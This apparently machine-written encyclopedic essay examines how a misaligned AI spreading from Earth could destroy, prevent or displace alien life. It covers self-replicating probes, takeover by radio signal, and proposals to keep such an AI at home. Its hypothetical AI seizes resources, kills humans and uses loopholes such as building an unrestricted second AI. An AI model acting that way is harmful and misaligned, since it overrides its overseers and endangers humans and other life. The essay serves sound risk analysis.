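# Harm that an expanding misaligned AI from Earth could do to alien life

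## What an expanding AI from Earth could do to life elsewhere

A misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its makers would endorse, and is powerful enough to act against their wishes. Most writing on the danger is about what it would do to humans. A smaller body of work is relevant to what would happen to alien life if the AI spread through space in search of energy and matter, including life that would otherwise have appeared later.

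A misaligned AI expanding from Earth could harm alien life within its reach or prevent it from ever existing. If there are many such victims, counting only human lives understates what is at stake in preventing misalignment. In science fiction and the search for alien intelligence, the threat is usually alien machines arriving at Earth instead.

### Why a misaligned AI might spread

The greatest concern is superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task. In its position statement *The Problem* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects human extinction if researchers build one with anything like present methods. Wells (2026) reported in *Driverless* that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within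 three years.

High intelligence does not guarantee goals that humans would like. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, including counting the grains of sand on one island or calculating the digits of pi forever. He argues that such an AI would still be partly predictable, because agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same means, such as energy, matter and safety, which help with almost any goal. He calls this thesis instrumental convergence. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, had already described tendencies toward self-protection and acquiring resources, which he expected in any sufficiently advanced AI unless its designers explicitly counteracted them.

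Bostrom applies the idea to space by arguing that an AI able to build one self-copying probe could reach an enormous number of stars using little more than the resources needed for that first probe. The extra resources it gained would not need to be worth much to justify building the probe. Even an AI whose goals concerned only its home planet could use distant matter to build defences for the planet, or computers to plan its management. An AI whose only goal was to make 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to recheck that it had made 32. Bostrom expects the usual result to be a sphere of machinery expanding from the AI's home planet at some fraction of the speed of light.

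He also assumes that the space is empty of intelligent life, which is the assumption in question here. He allows that an AI that started late might find that its neighbours already hold everything, and that the possibility of rivals complicates an AI's reasons in ways nobody yet understands well. That possibility need not make an AI more restrained. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, point out that a civilization with no use for other galaxies might still occupy them to keep a rival from taking them first, since occupying them takes so few resources.

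The harms below would arise only if someone builds a misaligned AI and it expands. Whether it would expand is disputed. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to argue that an agent with randomly selected desires would lean toward leaving less to chance and toward keeping its desires as they are, but would not be more likely than not to pursue resources.

### How far it could reach

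Armstrong and Sandberg were studying the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of aliens in such a large and old universe. To show that aliens could have reached the Milky Way from other galaxies, they worked out how humans could travel between galaxies with technology that known physics allows. Their figures apply equally to an AI, because the engineering does not depend on who launches the spacecraft.

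In their scheme, automated machines mine Mercury and turn its material into solar collectors that orbit the Sun. Each batch of collectors powers the mining for the next. If the work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels, and each batch takes five years to process and put in place, the machines use up the planet in about 31 years, mining most of it in the last four. The collectors then power fixed launchers, such as electromagnetic guns, which fire probes straight at other galaxies.

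Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that can use the rock and light at its destination to build copies of itself and many other things. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a replicator weighs 30 grams, partly because an acorn weighing about a gram can grow into a tree. Their upper bound is 500 tons. Most of the probe's mass at launch is the fuel it needs to stop, so how fast it can travel depends largely on the type of rocket it uses to brake.

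| Braking rocket | Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Mass of each probe | Greatest distance reached | Galaxies within range | Time to power the whole launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 tons | 4.0 billion light years | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tons | 7.6 billion light years | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 13.3 billion light years | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours |

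The last column shows how long the launch would need the collectors' full output. With 500-ton replicators, this time grows to between roughly 900 and 11,400 years, which is still very short on an astronomical scale.

Because the probes fly directly to their targets instead of hopping from star to star, two or three rounds of copying would be enough to reach every star within range. With so few generations, the AI's goals would have little opportunity to drift, so it would probably treat life near every star with the same regard, or lack of regard, that it had at the start.

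Armstrong and Sandberg consider the efficiency of the rockets and the amount of dust between galaxies the weakest parts of their design. At 99% of light speed, a dust grain of about a billionth of a gram can destroy a probe, so their design sends 40 probes to each galaxy at that speed. If large grains were ten times as common as Armstrong and Sandberg assume, travel beyond the Local Group, the Milky Way's small cluster of galaxies, would become difficult. The AI could then reach about 55 galaxies instead of hundreds of millions or more.

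The expansion of space sets an outer limit that better engineering cannot remove. Clusters of galaxies are moving apart at an accelerating rate. Light that leaves Earth today will therefore pass fewer and fewer galaxies as the distances ahead of it stretch, and it will never get past the galaxies that are now 16.5 billion light years away (Ord 2021, *The Edges of Our Universe*). Since nothing can outrun light, this boundary encloses everything that something leaving Earth now could ever reach. This region, the reachable universe (Ord's "affectable universe"), holds about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those in the part of the universe that astronomers can in principle observe today.

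Slower travel shrinks the sphere quickly. A probe that keeps up a constant fraction *f* of light speed gets *f* times as far as light does, and the volume within its range goes as the cube:

distance ≈ *f* × 16.5 billion light years

galaxies ≈ *f*³ × 20 billion

At a tenth of light speed, the AI could reach only a thousandth of the matter it could reach at light speed. At half of light speed, the formula gives about 2.5 billion galaxies, some twenty times Armstrong and Sandberg's figure for that speed. Most of the difference arises because their probes get one push at launch and then lose speed as space expands, while Ord's travellers stop along the way and accelerate again. Losing speed halves the distance the probes cover, which divides the volume by eight. The rest of the difference arises because Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies. A range of 100 million to 20 billion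 galaxies seems a fair summary. The number depends mainly on how fast the probes go and whether they refuel.

The AI would lose little by setting out late. About three galaxies become unreachable each year, or one in five billion of the total, and Ord calculates that a delay of a million years would lose only 0.02%. The journeys themselves would take much longer. Even at light speed, half of the reachable galaxies are more than 30 billion years away, and the universe is now 13.8 billion years old. Stars will still be burning in nearly all of them when a traveller arrives. Much of the life that the AI could destroy or prevent has therefore not yet begun, and a census of life today would leave it out.

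The limit depends on dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, continuing to behave as it seems to now. Measurements fit a constant density of dark energy but do not rule out the alternatives. If the acceleration eventually stopped, the number of galaxies within reach might be unlimited. Ord notes that an expanding civilization would then run into others on every side, however rare they were.

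### Who could be harmed, and how

A living world is a planet or moon with life of any kind. Many living worlds may have only microbes, as Earth did for most of its history. Others may have complex life, similar to plants and animals, but no technology. Some may have a quiet civilization, which is a technological civilization that does not expand visibly beyond its home region. It may not want to expand, may be unable to, or may not have started yet. Humanity is currently a quiet civilization.

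The remaining kind of victim is an expanding civilization, which spreads between stars or galaxies and keeps what it takes. Such civilizations may be biological or mechanical, and researchers also call them "grabby", "loud" or "space-faring". A misaligned AI that left Earth would be one too. An expanding civilization's territory is the part of the reachable universe that it holds once it has met its neighbours.

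The AI could harm these victims by destruction, by prevention or by displacement.

Destruction ends life that already exists. It would not require any hostility, or even contact. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a swarm of collectors around the Sun would take less than 0.1% of the mass of the planets, so probes could leave an inhabited planet physically untouched and still ruin it. If they built a complete swarm inside the planet's orbit, they would cut off its sunlight. Its forests would die. Microbes that lived deep in the rock on chemical energy might carry on, at least until the AI had a use for the rock. (Whether an AI would have reasons to leave living worlds alone is a separate question.)

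Prevention stops life that would otherwise have arisen. Suppose microbes would have appeared in a young planet's warm sea in another 200 million years, but probes arrive first and put the star to use. This would prevent a whole biosphere without killing anything. Prevention can also accompany destruction, as it would have if alien probes had come to Earth long ago. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached the Milky Way by now from more than 2.5 million galaxies if they had left two billion years ago. If such probes had taken over the Sun's output a billion years ago, they would have killed mostly microbes, but they would also have prevented nearly every animal that has ever lived, including humans.

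Displacement takes space that another expanding civilization would have used. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2017) provides a way to measure it. The paper models two civilizations that expand at the same speed and assumes that whichever reaches a galaxy first keeps all of it, since self-copying machines could fill a galaxy in less time than they need to cross to the next one. The boundary between the two territories then curves around the civilization that started expanding later.

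Suppose an AI leaves Earth now, and an alien civilization 3 billion light years away begins to expand when light from that departure reaches it. If both travel at half the speed of light, the aliens get about 37% of the volume they would have had to themselves, according to Olson's formula. If both travel at 90% of light speed, they get about 7%. Faster travel is worse for them because the AI has covered more of the distance by the time they start. The aliens lose what they would have done in the galaxies the AI takes, even if nobody lives there yet.

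An expanding civilization that already holds many galaxies would suffer mainly displacement. If the AI's probes reached the same civilization on its home planet, shortly before its first launch, they could destroy it and take its future territory as well. The harms also differ in how much we must assume about what would have happened without the AI. Destruction is a harm if something was alive and would have gone on living. Prevention is a harm only where life would otherwise have arisen, and valuing displacement requires some idea of what the aliens would have done with the space.

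A quiet civilization might have little chance to see the danger coming, because the probes follow close behind the light that would reveal them. Ord shows that a civilization expanding at half the speed of light first becomes visible from a given place when it has already come half the way there, and that the time between first sight and arrival shrinks toward zero as its speed approaches that of light. Over great distances, that time can still be many years. Ignoring the expansion of space, probes that crossed a billion light years at 99% of light speed would arrive about 10 million years after the light from their launch. That might be ample time to prepare, if the quiet civilization was watching and there was something to see. Ord adds that an expanding civilization could hide by delaying any conspicuous activity until the light from it would arrive too late to warn anyone.

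### From deadly probes to accidents with AI

Dangerous self-copying machines entered this subject as a possible explanation of the Fermi paradox. In "The Great Silence", a 1983 review of such explanations, the astronomer David Brin discussed "deadly probes", machines that travel from star to star and wipe out young civilizations, perhaps soon after they discover radio. Fred Saberhagen had been writing fiction about such machines, which he called Berserkers, since 1963. Brin observed that probes released by just one civilization could silence a whole galaxy and keep it silent.

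Armstrong and Sandberg think their results make the deadly-probes explanation less likely. Because putting a probe everywhere takes so few resources, a civilization that escaped notice would have to be very rare or in some peculiar place. Humans are still here and do not seem to be anywhere peculiar, which counts against deadly probes having already spread through this part of the universe. By the same reasoning, the neighbours of a future AI from Earth could not count on being overlooked.

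Brin's probes seek out civilizations in order to kill them. According to work on instrumental convergence, an AI could destroy civilizations without having that purpose. Olson, a physicist who models the spread of civilizations across the universe, brought this idea into the discussion of aliens. He wrote that even if most advanced species had given up all worldly ambition, their accidents with carelessly designed superintelligence would be "potentially one of the largest observable phenomena in the universe". Olson was writing about alien accidents, which astronomers on Earth might detect from a safe distance. An accident on Earth would be the same kind of event, and observers in other galaxies might be in its path. His remark also implies that being peaceful doesn't limit the harm a civilization can do, since one design failure could be enough.

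There are three broad views of how much possible harm to aliens adds to the case for preventing misalignment. The broadest is that every living world within the AI's reach is at stake, and the harm could far exceed anything that happens on Earth. The second is that the main loss would fall on alien civilizations that would have used the space well if the AI had not taken it. The third is that harm to aliens, even if real, adds little because the danger to humanity and its future already makes the case strong.

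## The view that every living world within reach is at stake

James Miller and Alexey Turchin (2025) make the boldest statement of this view in *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create*, which proposes warning aliens by radio. They argue that by racing to build superintelligence, humanity is gambling with its own survival, Earth's biosphere and, if life is common and superintelligence is rare, "the future of every living world within our region of the cosmos". They think the result could be trillions of times worse than anything humans have done so far, and that any utilitarian should see an urgent duty to reduce the risk.

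The stakes are highest if life starts easily but hardly ever goes on to build an AI, because the AI from Earth could then reach many defenceless living worlds that no other AI would have taken. If life is rare, there are few living worlds for it to harm. If superintelligence is common, many of the living worlds in its path are already near another superintelligence, which might defend them or might have destroyed them long ago.

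Miller and Turchin don't say how they got "trillions", but the number is not absurd. If the AI could reach 20 billion galaxies, 50 living worlds in each would make a trillion. If it could reach only 100 million galaxies, a trillion would require 10,000 in each, which is still very few for a galaxy with more than 100 billion stars. The victims could be this numerous if life is common and superintelligence is rare, but then something usually stops life from getting that far. If it usually stops life early, most of the victims would be microbes.

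Turchin (2018), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, had already proposed the term "a-risk" for an event in which humans drive aliens extinct or prevent them from ever appearing. His main examples included a wave of expansion by an AI from Earth and a physics experiment that triggers vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread outward and destroy everything it reached. He wrote that such a catastrophe would be morally worse than an existential risk, which threatens only humanity's future, because it would kill many more sentient beings. In a revised version of the paper, Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) made that comparison only for vacuum decay.

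Greg Colbourn and Ryan Carey also took this view in comments on Tabarrok's (2022) essay *Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?*. Tabarrok argued that discovering aliens should make human extinction matter less, since aliens could fill the future in humanity's place. Colbourn replied that AI threatens "our entire future light cone, including all the aliens in it", where "light cone" means the reachable universe. Carey wrote that Tabarrok's conclusion "can't be right, because things like AI could kill aliens".

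These replies limit Tabarrok's argument without refuting it. A pandemic that killed every human would not affect aliens, who could still take humanity's place. A misaligned AI might destroy the aliens too. AI is therefore one of the few causes of human extinction for which the existence of aliens could make the loss greater. Carey also thought there was at most a 50% chance that aliens exist. That doubt applies equally to the claim that AI would harm them, but a 50% chance would only halve the expected harm, which would still be very large.

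### The argument in steps

None of these writers sets the argument out in full. It needs five premises:

1. A misaligned AI leaves Earth and spreads through space. Everything that follows assumes this.
2. The AI reaches life that cannot resist it. This depends on how many living worlds it would reach first, and on how much of the reachable universe other expanding civilizations would claim.
3. The AI ends that life, or stops it from arising. This depends on whether the AI would have any reason to leave living worlds alone.
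4. The life matters morally. This depends on whether microbes count for anything, and on whether it is bad to prevent creatures who would otherwise have existed.
5. Humans could have prevented the loss by preventing the AI. This depends on whether another civilization would have taken the same worlds anyway, and on whether humans would have treated them any better.

The argument is strong because the loss stays large even under much more doubtful assumptions. Suppose the AI could reach 20 billion galaxies with one living world each. Suppose only a tenth of those worlds are defenceless, the AI ends life on a tenth of these, and a tenth of the worlds it ruins would otherwise have survived. The loss is still 20 million living worlds. To show that the harm is small, a critic has to show that one of these fractions is close to zero, or that there are far fewer living worlds to begin with.

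Some critics might challenge the third premise because an AI would gain little from wiping out microbes. But an AI could wipe them out without being hostile to them. The physicist Alexander Berezin, quoted in The Next Web (2020), thinks an expanding civilization would probably destroy other life without noticing it.

The fifth premise, which is easier to overlook, is that humans would spare at least some of the life that a misaligned AI would destroy. Turchin counts a wave of expansion as a danger to aliens whether or not the AI behind it is friendly to humans. If humans with a well-behaved AI would have used up the same planets, preventing misalignment would do nothing for whatever lived there, so the strongest version of the view needs this premise.

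### Harm by signal

Miller and Turchin expect the AI's fastest route to other civilizations to be radio. The AI would transmit a message that induces its recipients to build a copy of the AI, which would then take over their civilization. In *A for Andromeda*, a 1961 BBC television series that the astronomer Fred Hoyle helped create, scientists on Earth receive such a message and build the computer it describes.

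*The Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Possibility of Finding Alien AI* (2018), Turchin's article on the same danger to Earth, lists the conditions that would make this route effective: aliens exist, AI is possible, the program is small, civilizations are far apart, and spacecraft are slow. If probes can travel at 99% of the speed of light, the signal adds little because they arrive soon after it. At half the speed of light, the signal matters much more, because it can reach eight times as many galaxies as the probes. Each civilization that built the AI would also become a new centre of expansion, endangering living worlds that probes from Earth would reach late or never.

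A signal does not directly threaten microbes, animals, or a civilization without radio receivers. Turchin thinks that a civilization is vulnerable only between building its first computers and building its own advanced AI, which for humans may be about a century. This period is very short, but a transmitter that ran for billions of years could reach each civilization as it entered it.

Humans are the only example we have of how a civilization that listens for alien signals prepares for harmful ones. *Pluribus and the Alien Trojan Horse* (Cooper, 2026) reports that Michael Garrett, who directs the Jodrell Bank Centre for Astrophysics in England, considers the concern about such signals legitimate. Cooper thinks the risk is small. Garrett is leading a revision of the principles that astronomers follow when they search for alien signals, and he told Cooper that the new draft does not explicitly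 address harmful signals.

### The proposal to broadcast a warning

Miller and Turchin want to warn other civilizations while humans still control Earth's transmitters. The message would say that humans may soon create a dangerous AI and that later messages from Earth could be traps. It would advise aliens not to run programs sent from Earth, or build anything its messages describe, until they have somehow verified that no malicious AI is in control there. It could also propose that every civilization receiving it treat an AI better if that AI treated its creators well, with humans doing the same for any AI those civilizations create.

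The broadcast could use existing equipment, such as the Deep Space Network, NASA's antennas for communicating with distant spacecraft. Miller and Turchin suggest aiming at remote targets first, including the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away. They think nearby aliens probably know about Earth already, while distant ones would have longer to prepare. If the warning kept the AI's signal from working, the AI would have to send probes to Andromeda instead. At 90% of the speed of light, these would arrive about 280,000 years after the warning.

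Miller and Turchin claim benefits that would go mostly to humans. Aliens secretly watching Earth might treat humans better for having sent a warning. An AI considering a takeover would expect to expand more slowly afterwards, so it would have less to gain from the risk. If it took over anyway, the proposed rule would give it a reason to keep humans alive and treat them decently. The warning would also show other people how serious the danger is.

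This is a change of emphasis for Turchin. In 2018 he was very sceptical of radioing aliens for help, which he called a "gesture of despair" unless they were already hiding in the Solar System. He and Denkenberger explained that a reply from another star would take decades and probably come too late. The new proposal avoids this problem because a message can influence an AI on Earth even if no alien answers.

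#### Could anyone receive it?

Commenters on the proposal doubted that a message could reach Andromeda, and one asked how large a receiver the aliens would need. A defender replied that specialists probably have such calculations, and that an advanced civilization might have a receiver as large as a Dyson sphere, a structure built around a star.

*Earth Detecting Earth* (Sheikh, Huston and colleagues, 2025) estimates how far away humanity could detect its own technology. With an hour of observation, the best radio array expected in the near future could detect a radar like the one at Arecibo in Puerto Rico, which collapsed in 2020, from 12,000 light years away. It could detect the Deep Space Network from 65 light years away. *Detecting Extraterrestrial Civilizations That Employ an Earth-level Deep Space Network* (Fan, Wright and Lazio, 2025) gives about 23 light years for a typical transmission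 from the network, but it assumes a less sensitive receiver and a signal spread over a wider band.

Andromeda is about 200 times as far away as the greatest of these distances. Signals weaken with the square of distance, so a receiver there would need more than 40,000 times the collecting area, equivalent to a single dish about 42 kilometres across. That dish could detect a pure tone, but reading a message would take a much larger one. According to Sheikh and colleagues' formula, a dish in Andromeda would have to be about 3,300 kilometres across, almost as wide as the Moon, to read something like the 1974 Arecibo message if it were sent only once. A smaller dish would be enough if the message were repeated, because the aliens could combine the copies. Aiming would be less of a problem, because the narrowest beam that Fan and colleagues list for the network would be about 1,700 light years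 wide when it reached Andromeda and would cover a great many stars.

So the defender is right that a large enough receiver could pick up the warning. But another commenter pointed out that aliens who can build a dish the size of the Moon have probably either solved the problem of AI or become AIs themselves. The reply was that humans could ask them for help, and that the message would expose Earth's AI as possibly misaligned, forcing it to try harder to seem aligned. Those benefits go to humans, so they do little to support the claim that the message would protect aliens.

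Timing is an even greater difficulty. One commenter thought that a civilization would benefit from the warning for only a couple of centuries, between discovering radio and either destroying itself or becoming wiser, and that the chance of reaching one at the right moment was close to zero. The reply was that the broadcast would cost little and the potential benefit was enormous, so even a tiny chance could justify it. But the same reasoning applies to tiny chances of harm, and another commenter suggested that the message might give aliens the idea of building an artificial mind. A short broadcast also passes each star only once, while the AI could keep transmitting its trap indefinitely, so a civilization that built its first radio telescope after the warning had passed would receive only the AI's signal.

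#### Credibility, exposure and reciprocity

Miller and Turchin accept that the warning could damage humanity's credibility. If humans later built an aligned AI, aliens might distrust everything it sent. They answer that silence is also risky, because aliens could take it for selfish concealment. They also admit that the campaign would seem strange to most people and could discredit the AI safety movement. A commenter recommended polling the public and astronomers first. A defender of the proposal replied that anyone with a transmitter could go ahead alone, and that a debate would take many years to reach agreement. This reply doesn't address the worry about reputation, and the same defender said that the transmission must be public to restrain the AI.

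A common objection to sending any message into space is that it could reveal Earth to hostile aliens. Miller and Turchin reply that any aliens able to harm humans almost certainly know already that Earth has life, since its atmosphere has shown chemical signs of life for hundreds of millions of years. They also argue that by the time anyone could respond, humans would almost certainly have created a superintelligence that could defend them. This second reply is weaker, because the reason for sending the warning is that the superintelligence may not be on humanity's side.

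To apply the proposed rule of rewarding AIs that treat their creators well, aliens would have to find out what the AI had done on Earth, and civilizations that may never have met would have to follow the same policy. If they do confer, older civilizations have probably told the others about Earth already, so the broadcast adds little. Miller and Turchin could reply that the AI only has to be unsure. If humans had sent the message to Andromeda, the AI would have to wait about five million years for light to make the round trip before it could conclude that nobody there would answer. But a superintelligence could work out that aliens might be watching even if humans had never sent a message, so the broadcast helps only to the extent that it makes the AI take this possibility more seriously.

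These problems weaken the case for sending a warning, but not the argument that living worlds are at stake. Most living worlds may have nobody who could receive a warning. If the danger to those worlds is real, humans can protect them only by not building the AI, which Miller and Turchin agree would be far more effective than a warning.

### Aliens who act first

In *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (2011), Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman describe many ways contact with aliens could go. One is an accident of the kind Olson described, in which a benevolent alien civilization releases an AI it cannot control, and the AI probably destroys humanity. Baum and colleagues considered only effects on humans, to keep their paper short, but they called effects on nonhumans an important subject for future work.

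In another of their scenarios, aliens have universalist ethics, meaning they value the same things equally wherever they occur. If such aliens valued civilizations, they would normally want humanity to survive. But they might see how fast humans are expanding on Earth and conclude that humans would go on to destroy other civilizations. If they doubted humans would change course, they might destroy humanity first to protect the others. Baum and colleagues think such a strike would be most likely early in the expansion, because a civilization may become harder to destroy as it spreads. They suggest aliens could notice the expansion through the greenhouse gases it adds to Earth's atmosphere. They give no probability for any of their scenarios.

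A misaligned AI about to leave Earth would fit this description better than humanity does. Aliens who reasoned this way would want to stop it before its first launch, while everything it controlled was still on one planet, along with any humans it had not already killed. Miller and Turchin likewise doubt that watching aliens would let humans build an AI that could consume the galaxy, but they are unsure whether the aliens would intervene peacefully or annihilate humanity. Such aliens would make the AI less dangerous to other living worlds. They would also give humans another reason not to build it, since humans might die when the aliens tried to stop it.

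To stop the AI, the guardians would have to be close to Earth already. Earth's atmosphere changed in about 1850. If aliens noticed the change and sent a weapon at nearly the speed of light, it could have arrived by now only if they were within about 90 light years. Aliens much farther away might not learn about the AI until its probes were well on their way. Unless guardians are stationed throughout the galaxy, an AI that began expanding soon after its creation would probably escape them.

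Baum and colleagues advise humanity to avoid looking like a rapidly expanding civilization. The proposed warning would go against this advice by telling every listener that something from Earth may soon try to take over their worlds. Miller and Turchin rely on aliens to reward the honesty, but universalist aliens who believed the warning might decide that it was safer to attack.

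## The view that the main loss falls on alien civilizations that would have used the space well

The second view is about alien civilizations that would have expanded beyond their own planets, unlike most of the life at stake in the first view. A misaligned AI from Earth could reach many galaxies before they do. If they would have filled those galaxies with good lives, taking that space first could be the greatest harm the AI does to anyone outside Earth.

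This view grew out of an argument that seems to support the opposite conclusion. Tabarrok imagines a student who finds city lights on the night side of a planet orbiting the nearest star. Two civilizations so close together would suggest that the galaxy has billions. If alien lives matter morally, and future lives matter as much as present ones, the galaxy would fill with valuable lives whether or not humans expanded, and most of what humans gained by expanding would come at the expense of the aliens they displaced.

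Tabarrok applies this to a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought going from 99% to 100% was worse than going from peace to 99%, because it would also destroy humanity's future. Tabarrok answers that if aliens will create a valuable future anyway, the first 99% of deaths matter more than the last 1%. William Kiely objects in the comments that humans could soon create far more value in the Solar System alone than they now create on Earth. That would keep the last 1% important, but only because of what humans could do before aliens arrived or in the space aliens left them.

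Bostrom had proposed maximizing the chance of avoiding an existential disaster, even if that reduced expected gains. Tabarrok argues that if aliens guarantee the future, people can accept a greater risk of extinction in exchange for a greater chance of something wonderful. AI and biotechnology could each lead to either result, so he thinks the discovery of aliens would make both look much better.

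That may be right for biotechnology, since aliens could still use the galaxies after an engineered pandemic. But anyone who takes a risk with AI risks the aliens' future along with humanity's, and the better the aliens would have used the space, the more could be lost.

### Riché's model

In *Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis*, a series of online posts, Riché (2025) works out what this reasoning implies for AI safety. He starts from the hypotheses that other expanding civilizations would claim most of the resources a civilization from Earth would otherwise use, and that they would produce about as much value with each unit of resources. If both are true, the universe would contain about as much value whether or not Earth ever produced an expanding civilization.

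For the first hypothesis, Riché uses 84%, the share of Earth's potential resources that other civilizations would recover. *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, a post in the series, gives this as a best guess and 64% as a conservative one. Both figures depend on a disputed theory of rational choice, and under that theory's main rival the hypothesis is mostly false. For the second hypothesis, he uses 90%. Multiplying 84% by 90% implies that aliens would make up for about three quarters of the value lost if nothing from Earth expanded.

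The model counts an aligned civilization from Earth as worth 1 and a misaligned AI's future as worth 0. It covers only the long-run use of space, so the deaths of everyone on Earth don't enter into it. The expected value is:

U = S·A + (1 − S)·C

Here *S* is the chance that Earth produces an expanding civilization, whether human or machine. *A* is the chance that this civilization is aligned, given that it expands. *C* is the value that aliens would produce if nothing from Earth took the space. Riché sets *C* at 0.75·*A* and then holds it fixed, since he assumes that what humans do does not affect how well aliens fare.

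In his optimistic case, humans have an even chance of aligning their AI. An aligned civilization always expands, and a misaligned AI expands half the time. Of 100 such Earths, 50 would send out an aligned civilization, 25 would send out a misaligned AI, and 25 would send out nothing. S is therefore 0.75, A is 50/75 or about 0.67, and C is 0.5.

Suppose people could prevent extinction on one of the 25 Earths that would have sent out nothing. That Earth would then produce an expanding civilization with the usual two-in-three chance of being aligned, worth 0.67 on average. Aliens would have produced 0.5 in the same space, so the gain is about 0.17. Suppose instead that people could stop one of the 25 misaligned AIs from expanding. The AI would have produced nothing of value and the aliens would produce 0.5, so the gain is 0.5. By this measure, stopping a misaligned AI from expanding is three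 times as valuable as preventing extinction.

| Change (value per unit of probability) | Optimistic case, no aliens | Optimistic case, with aliens | Pessimistic case, no aliens | Pessimistic case, with aliens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing extinction | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Stopping a misaligned AI from expanding | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.015 |
| Making an expanding civilization aligned instead of misaligned | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

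As the bottom row shows, replacing an expanding misaligned AI with an aligned civilization is worth 1 whether or not there are aliens, because either one would take the same galaxies from them. Displacement therefore adds to the case for preventing misalignment only if the alternative is that nothing from Earth expands, or that whatever expands leaves more room for others. But aliens do change how misalignment compares with other disasters. In Riché's model, their existence removes three quarters of the long-run reason to prevent a deadly pandemic and none of the reason to align an AI that is going to expand.

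In the pessimistic case, the chance of alignment is 1%. Of 1,000 Earths, 10 would send out an aligned civilization, 495 would send out a misaligned AI, and 495 would send out nothing. A falls to about 0.02 and C to about 0.015. Preventing extinction is then worth 0.005, and stopping a misaligned AI from expanding is worth 0.015.

Stopping misaligned AIs becomes nearly worthless when nearly every AI is misaligned, because C depends on A. Riché assumes that aliens fail at alignment as often as humans do. If nearly all of them fail, the galaxies that a misaligned AI from Earth left alone would nearly always go to a misaligned AI from somewhere else.

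Riché also adjusts his results for difficulty, assuming that a probability near 50% is easier to shift than one near 0% or 100%. After this adjustment, stopping expansion is worth 56% as much as improving alignment in the optimistic case and 19% as much in the pessimistic case.

### If aliens are better at alignment

How often aliens fail probably depends on why humans would fail. If giving any artificial mind the right goals is very hard, most aliens will fail too. If humans would fail because rival companies and countries rush, aliens with less rivalry could do much better.

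Nate Soares of MIRI guessed in 2022 that about a third of technologically advanced species destroy themselves with misaligned AI. He was much more pessimistic about humans. He expected many species to be smarter or better coordinated than humans at the same stage, and thought a hive mind, for example, would have no need to rush.

Suppose humans have only a 1% chance of success, as in Riché's pessimistic case, but two thirds of expanding alien civilizations are aligned. With his other figures unchanged, C rises to about 0.5. Stopping a misaligned AI from expanding is again worth about 0.5, but preventing human extinction is now worth about −0.48. Taken literally, this means that the universe would be better off if humans died out before building an AI that could expand. Riché acknowledges that people who think humans are unusually bad at alignment could reach such a result. This result is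 a reason to be careful with the model, which leaves out everyone now alive.

Riché's account of how civilizations expand gives some reason to doubt that careful species hold most of the space. He thinks that most resources will go to the civilizations that start first, after a long series of nearly winner-take-all contests between species, regions, states and companies. A hive mind that spent a million years making its AI safe would lose very little of the reachable universe to the expansion of the universe itself, but it could lose a good deal to a hastier neighbour. If speed decides who gets the space, the typical expanding civilization may have hurried as much as humans are hurrying.

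The other assumption that could change the result is that a misaligned AI's future is worth nothing. Riché notes that some writers expect it to have positive value and others expect it to be worse than nothing. Participants disagreed about this in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), an online debate about whether to prioritize preventing extinction or improving the future. MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, thought there was at least an 80% chance of many conscious AIs if AI took over. Greg Colbourn expected a single AI with no consciousness and nothing that humans value.

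Suppose a misaligned AI's future has some value, and the same value whether humans or aliens built the AI. In Riché's optimistic case, stopping the AI from Earth would still be worthwhile unless its future was worth more than two thirds as much as an aligned AI's. In his pessimistic case, the threshold is only about 6%, because the AI that eventually replaced it would nearly always be misaligned too, so stopping the first would mostly leave some of the space unused. If a misaligned AI would instead fill space with suffering, stopping it is worth more than Riché's figures suggest.

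### Keeping a misaligned AI at home

Riché's main proposal is to lower the chance that an AI expands into space if alignment fails. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, the first post in his series, suggests training early AI systems to actively prefer not to colonize space. Developers could remove this preference if they later found that their AI was aligned and accepted correction.

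The plan could make a difference only if expansion is not already certain. Riché gives several reasons to think it isn't. Killing all humans takes less ability than killing them and then surviving without them, because an AI could probably do the necessary intellectual work before machines could do all the manual work that keeps it running. He also expects developers to train AIs not to care much about their own survival or their long-term influence, although a misaligned AI might not keep those attitudes.

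*Strategic Moderation Goals* proposed a related plan in 2023, which is to make the AI dislike something that humans don't care about, such as a certain shape of crystal. Anyone the AI threatened, including nearby aliens, could then threaten to make some. The post raises the most obvious difficulty, that developers with too little control over an AI's goals to keep it from killing everyone may also be unable to give it any other goal they choose. It argues that this dislike would be easier to instil than human values because it is much simpler, and that training could miss its target and still succeed, since almost any harmless dislike would work.

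A preference for staying at home is also simple, but it leaves less room for error. An AI that disliked founding colonies might still send machines to mine other stars for use on Earth, or build a second AI without that dislike. The more its other goals would benefit from distant resources, the more reason it would have to look for such loopholes.

*De-emphasise alignment, emphasise restraint* tries to remove that reason by proposing AIs without "scope-sensitive" goals, which are goals that more resources can always serve better, such as maximizing profit. Finding a cure for cancer would be an acceptable goal. The post identifies instrumental convergence as the main technical problem, because even an AI with a modest goal might keep gathering resources to make sure it had succeeded. A commenter pointed out that people could also get around this restriction by giving one AI the limited task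 of writing a plan for maximizing profit and a second AI the limited task of carrying it out.

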